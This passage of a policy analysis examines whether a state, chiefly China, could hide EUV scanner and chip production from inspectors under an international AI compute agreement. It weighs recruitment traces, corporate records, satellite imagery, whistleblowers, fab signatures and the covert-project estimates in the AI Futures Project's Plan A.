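Recruitment can show what a secret programme is trying to build. Huawei recruiters have approached Chinese employees of ASML in the Netherlands since at least 2020, according to two of those employees. Lin Nan, who used to lead ASML's work on light sources, now heads a team in Shanghai that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. In March 2025 an optics institute in Changchun advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers on its website. Together, these facts could have shown that China was making a serious attempt at EUV, but not that a prototype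 was running in Shenzhen.

The project did more to hide its staff once they arrived. Reuters reports that recruits received identity cards in false names and had to use those names at work. Many had recently retired from ASML, and European privacy law limits how closely the company can track former employees. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) cites one China watcher who suggested that the affair was a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities.

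China will need fewer foreign recruits as its own engineers gain experience. Aishengna, for example, drew its teams from other Chinese companies. Inspectors would then have to notice experienced people leaving declared toolmakers. Only two of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared include monitoring where researchers work, and both concern AI researchers.

### Traces that remain

Companies in a domestic supply chain still have to register, buy land, hire workers and pay suppliers. Potkin used corporate records to establish Aishengna's founding date, capital and owners, and found that it shared a Shanghai address with Yuliangsheng. By then, Aishengna had existed for almost three years. Such records are most useful to someone who already has a name to look up.

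The host state also controls access to these records. The AI Futures Project could not check Yuliangsheng's founding date because the web page it needed was blocked outside China. An agreement could give inspectors the right to search company registers and customs records, but a government could keep a secret military plant out of both. Procurement evidence would be stronger if inspectors could get it from the sellers as well as the buyer, as they could when the sellers were foreign.

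Satellite images are better for finding fabs than for finding toolmakers' plants. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* proposes watching industrial construction for new advanced fabs, which need large buildings, clean water and a lot of power. A scanner assembly hall needs a cleanroom but could look like many other electronics factories from above.

Research on data centres suggests that undeclared assembly halls would be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all the smaller ones. Large data centres have distinctive cooling equipment, whereas small ones have the same air conditioning as shops and offices. An assembly hall probably has even fewer distinguishing features than a small data centre.

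An unusual scanner design might not make a hidden tool much easier to find either. The particle accelerator that Tsinghua University has proposed as an EUV light source would need a ring 100 to 150 metres in circumference, according to Tom's Hardware. A circular ring of that size would be about 32 to 48 metres across, so it would fit inside an ordinary warehouse.

Laboratories can also cut open finished chips and measure their features to identify the generation of manufacturing technology and, often, whether the fab used multipatterning. Identifying the scanner that printed a chip is much harder. CSIS attributes China's 7 nm chips to ASML machines that China had stockpiled, though some people took the chips as evidence of a domestic breakthrough when they appeared. A secret programme could also keep its chips in its own data centres, where no laboratory could buy one.

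Insiders were the main source for all three disclosures in the chronology. Each disclosure relied on a few anonymous people, and Aishengna's name came from only one. Five of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include whistleblower protections. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, including for checking claims about chip production.

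The chance that someone reports an undeclared project depends on how many people understand the whole of it. If each of them has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report that year is 63% with 1,000 such people and about 10% with 100. Secrecy can keep that number small, and China's projects already practice it. Huawei isolates its chip teams from one another, and staff on sensitive work face limits on their phones and often sleep at the site. A worker who polishes lenses may not know whether they are for a declared or an undeclared scanner.

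An insider in China would also take a great personal risk, because the EUV project is classified as a matter of national security. A treaty could promise protection and safe passage abroad, but a government breaking the treaty might not honour that promise. People who travel, have retired or work for foreign suppliers may be easier to reach.

National intelligence agencies can combine all this evidence with intercepted messages and reports from their own informants. According to Baker, agencies already volunteer tips to the IAEA about possible secret nuclear sites, and its inspectors then investigate. Inspectors do this much more often in countries with an Additional Protocol, where the political barrier to a visit is lower.

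Baker finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures. The older IAEA system missed secret facilities, but the weapons programmes behind them were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon. This record is encouraging, but it includes only a few known attempts to cheat the stronger systems, and it would omit any violation that went undetected. The chronology likewise omits any scanner programme that went unreported.

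For scanners, most of the useful intelligence would come from governments that compete with China. American officials claimed that an EUV scanner might be operating there but published no evidence. An inspectorate could not simply accept such a tip, so it would need the right to inspect undeclared buildings. Six of the eight proposals include challenge inspections, which inspectors can demand when they suspect a violation, but Koopmanschap and Barten classify these inspections mainly as a check on facilities already under control. An agreement on tools would have to extend the right explicitly to places that the host state says have nothing to do with chips.

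### Whether the fab gives the tool away

A hidden scanner is harmless until someone uses it to make chips, which also requires a cleanroom, other process tools, photomasks, chemicals and trained staff. Inspectors who miss the plant that built the scanner could therefore still find it by finding the fab that uses it.

This works best if the state installs the scanner in a declared fab, where inspectors check machines against the register and the operator would have to explain any extra wafers.

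A secret fab would avoid those checks but would be harder to hide than the plant that built its scanners, because it would run day and night and need regular deliveries of gases and chemicals. But other kinds of factories show these signs too. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that fabs, smelters, paper mills and chemical plants all draw power steadily, so electricity records alone might not distinguish a secret fab from the others.

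The state would then need somewhere to run the chips. In the low case of the earlier calculation, one scanner could support production of 179,000 H100-equivalents a year. At Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 10 megawatts for every 10,000 H100s, a year's output would need roughly 180 megawatts. A data centre of that size would be difficult to conceal. The state could divide the chips among 18 sites of about 10,000 each, near the size where satellite detection begins to fail, or among 180 sites of about 1,000 each. Smaller sites would be harder to find individually, but running more of them would mean that more people knew about the programme.

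These later signs would not help if the state stored its extra scanners. Crated machines in a warehouse use almost no power, need few staff and produce no chips. The state could install them after leaving the agreement, when inspectors no longer had access. Evidence from the fab would then come too late to prevent the build-up.

Storing undeclared tools has practical limits, because a new scanner model needs long testing on real wafers. JP Morgan Chase analysts wrote after the Aishengna report that high-volume production depends on yield, alignment, speed and reliability over thousands of wafer runs. A secret toolmaker without access to a fab would struggle to find and fix its machine's faults.

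A state could get around this by copying a scanner that its declared industry had already tested. A secret plant could use the same drawings and suppliers, and perhaps some of the same engineers. This is probably the most dangerous kind of undeclared line, and it would become easier to set up as the declared industry grew. The risk is another reason to monitor the few plants that can make projection lenses.

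### How difficult covert production would be

Most researchers who have studied secret production of advanced AI chips think it would be very hard today. Scher and Thiergart argued in 2024 that, because the supply chain is so narrow, tracking critical equipment such as EUV scanners would probably make it feasible to prevent such production for years. They made an exception for new production methods, particularly if a state could use highly capable AI to develop them.

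Koopmanschap and Barten similarly consider a covert fab for frontier AI chips infeasible because it would be too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for the next few years. But they think a covert fab will become feasible as the computing power needed for a violation falls, since a smaller and simpler fab would then be enough.

If the number of chips a project needs fell threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues give for training computation, a project that needs 100,000 H100s today would need about 1,200 after four years. A fab that was far too small to matter at first could then make enough chips for a serious violation.

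Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to lose the ability to find hidden chips before covert fabs could defeat an agreement, because a secret fab would still be easier to find than a secret data centre large enough for the same violation. This is a good reason to put more effort into finding existing chips at the start. It is less reassuring over a longer period, because hidden tools could keep replacing chips that inspectors found or that wore out.

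Both analyses also rely on a short list of suppliers, such as ASML for EUV scanners. Koopmanschap and Barten list no Chinese companies, and 7 nm-class chips do not require EUV. They acknowledge that they did not model how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home, which is the central difficulty with domestic tools.

A state probably could not build an entire secret supply chain for advanced chips today, but one with a large legal industry would not need to. It could hide a few scanners and take its process tools, chemicals and memory from declared companies, a little at a time. Inspectors could discover each diversion, but they would be looking for small discrepancies in a large industry rather than a complete second supply chain.

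The exception for highly capable AI has also become more important since 2024. The AI Futures Project expects AI to help with the millions of lines of software in an EUV scanner, and perhaps to improve simulations so that fewer physical experiments are needed. Engineers would still have to make the lenses and test the machine on wafers, but AI could let a smaller secret team do the design work, which would leave fewer insiders to report it.

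### What Plan A assumes

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, assumes that neither government will trust the other. As Astral Codex Ten describes the plan's rules, factories that make AI chips, customers who buy them and data centres that host them would have to register and accept inspections, but the list does not include toolmakers.

The plan allows for inspectors missing some chips. It aims to track 98.5% of chips, according to a short summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates how much China could hide if it began a year before the deal and the United States carried out the plan competently. According to the supplement's figures, as quoted by a commenter under *Additional research for Plan A*, a post from the AI Futures Project, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI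 computing power by the start of the deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before any allowance for later detection.

That estimate covers chips diverted before the agreement begins, not chips that hidden tools make afterwards. In the low case, a single hidden scanner would take more than eight years to support production of another 1.5 million H100-equivalents, even with enough memory and other equipment. Ten scanners could do it in about ten months. Hidden chips would therefore probably be the larger danger at first, though hidden tools could become a danger later.

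Plan A favors slowing algorithmic progress over slowing growth in computing power, partly to keep any covert project small by comparison. Algorithms can spread to a secret project but declared chips cannot, so a fixed number of hidden chips matters less as the declared stock grows. Undeclared tools would weaken that protection, because the hidden stock could grow too.

According to the summary, the plan assumes it will take about ten years before untrackable computing power becomes feasible. If that period began with a deal around 2030, it would end around 2040. The AI Futures Project's own forecast, published a month before the plan, puts large-scale use of Chinese immersion scanners for 7 nm chips around 2035. The two estimates are compatible if inspectors can monitor Chinese toolmakers, or if secret production takes several years longer than legal production. Otherwise, the ten-year assumption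 looks optimistic.

Consumer electronics are another possible source of untracked computing power. Astral Codex Ten reports the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would need 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, and argues that even China could not organise this secretly. A hidden scanner making dedicated AI chips would involve far fewer machines and people.

*Additional research for Plan A* says that many members of the AI Futures Project team had different intuitions about covert projects, and lists better ways to prevent, deter and detect them as a research priority. A useful next step would be to estimate separately how many chips a state could hide before a deal and how many it could make afterwards with undeclared tools. The second estimate would need updating as Chinese toolmakers improve, even if inspectors found no evidence of cheating.
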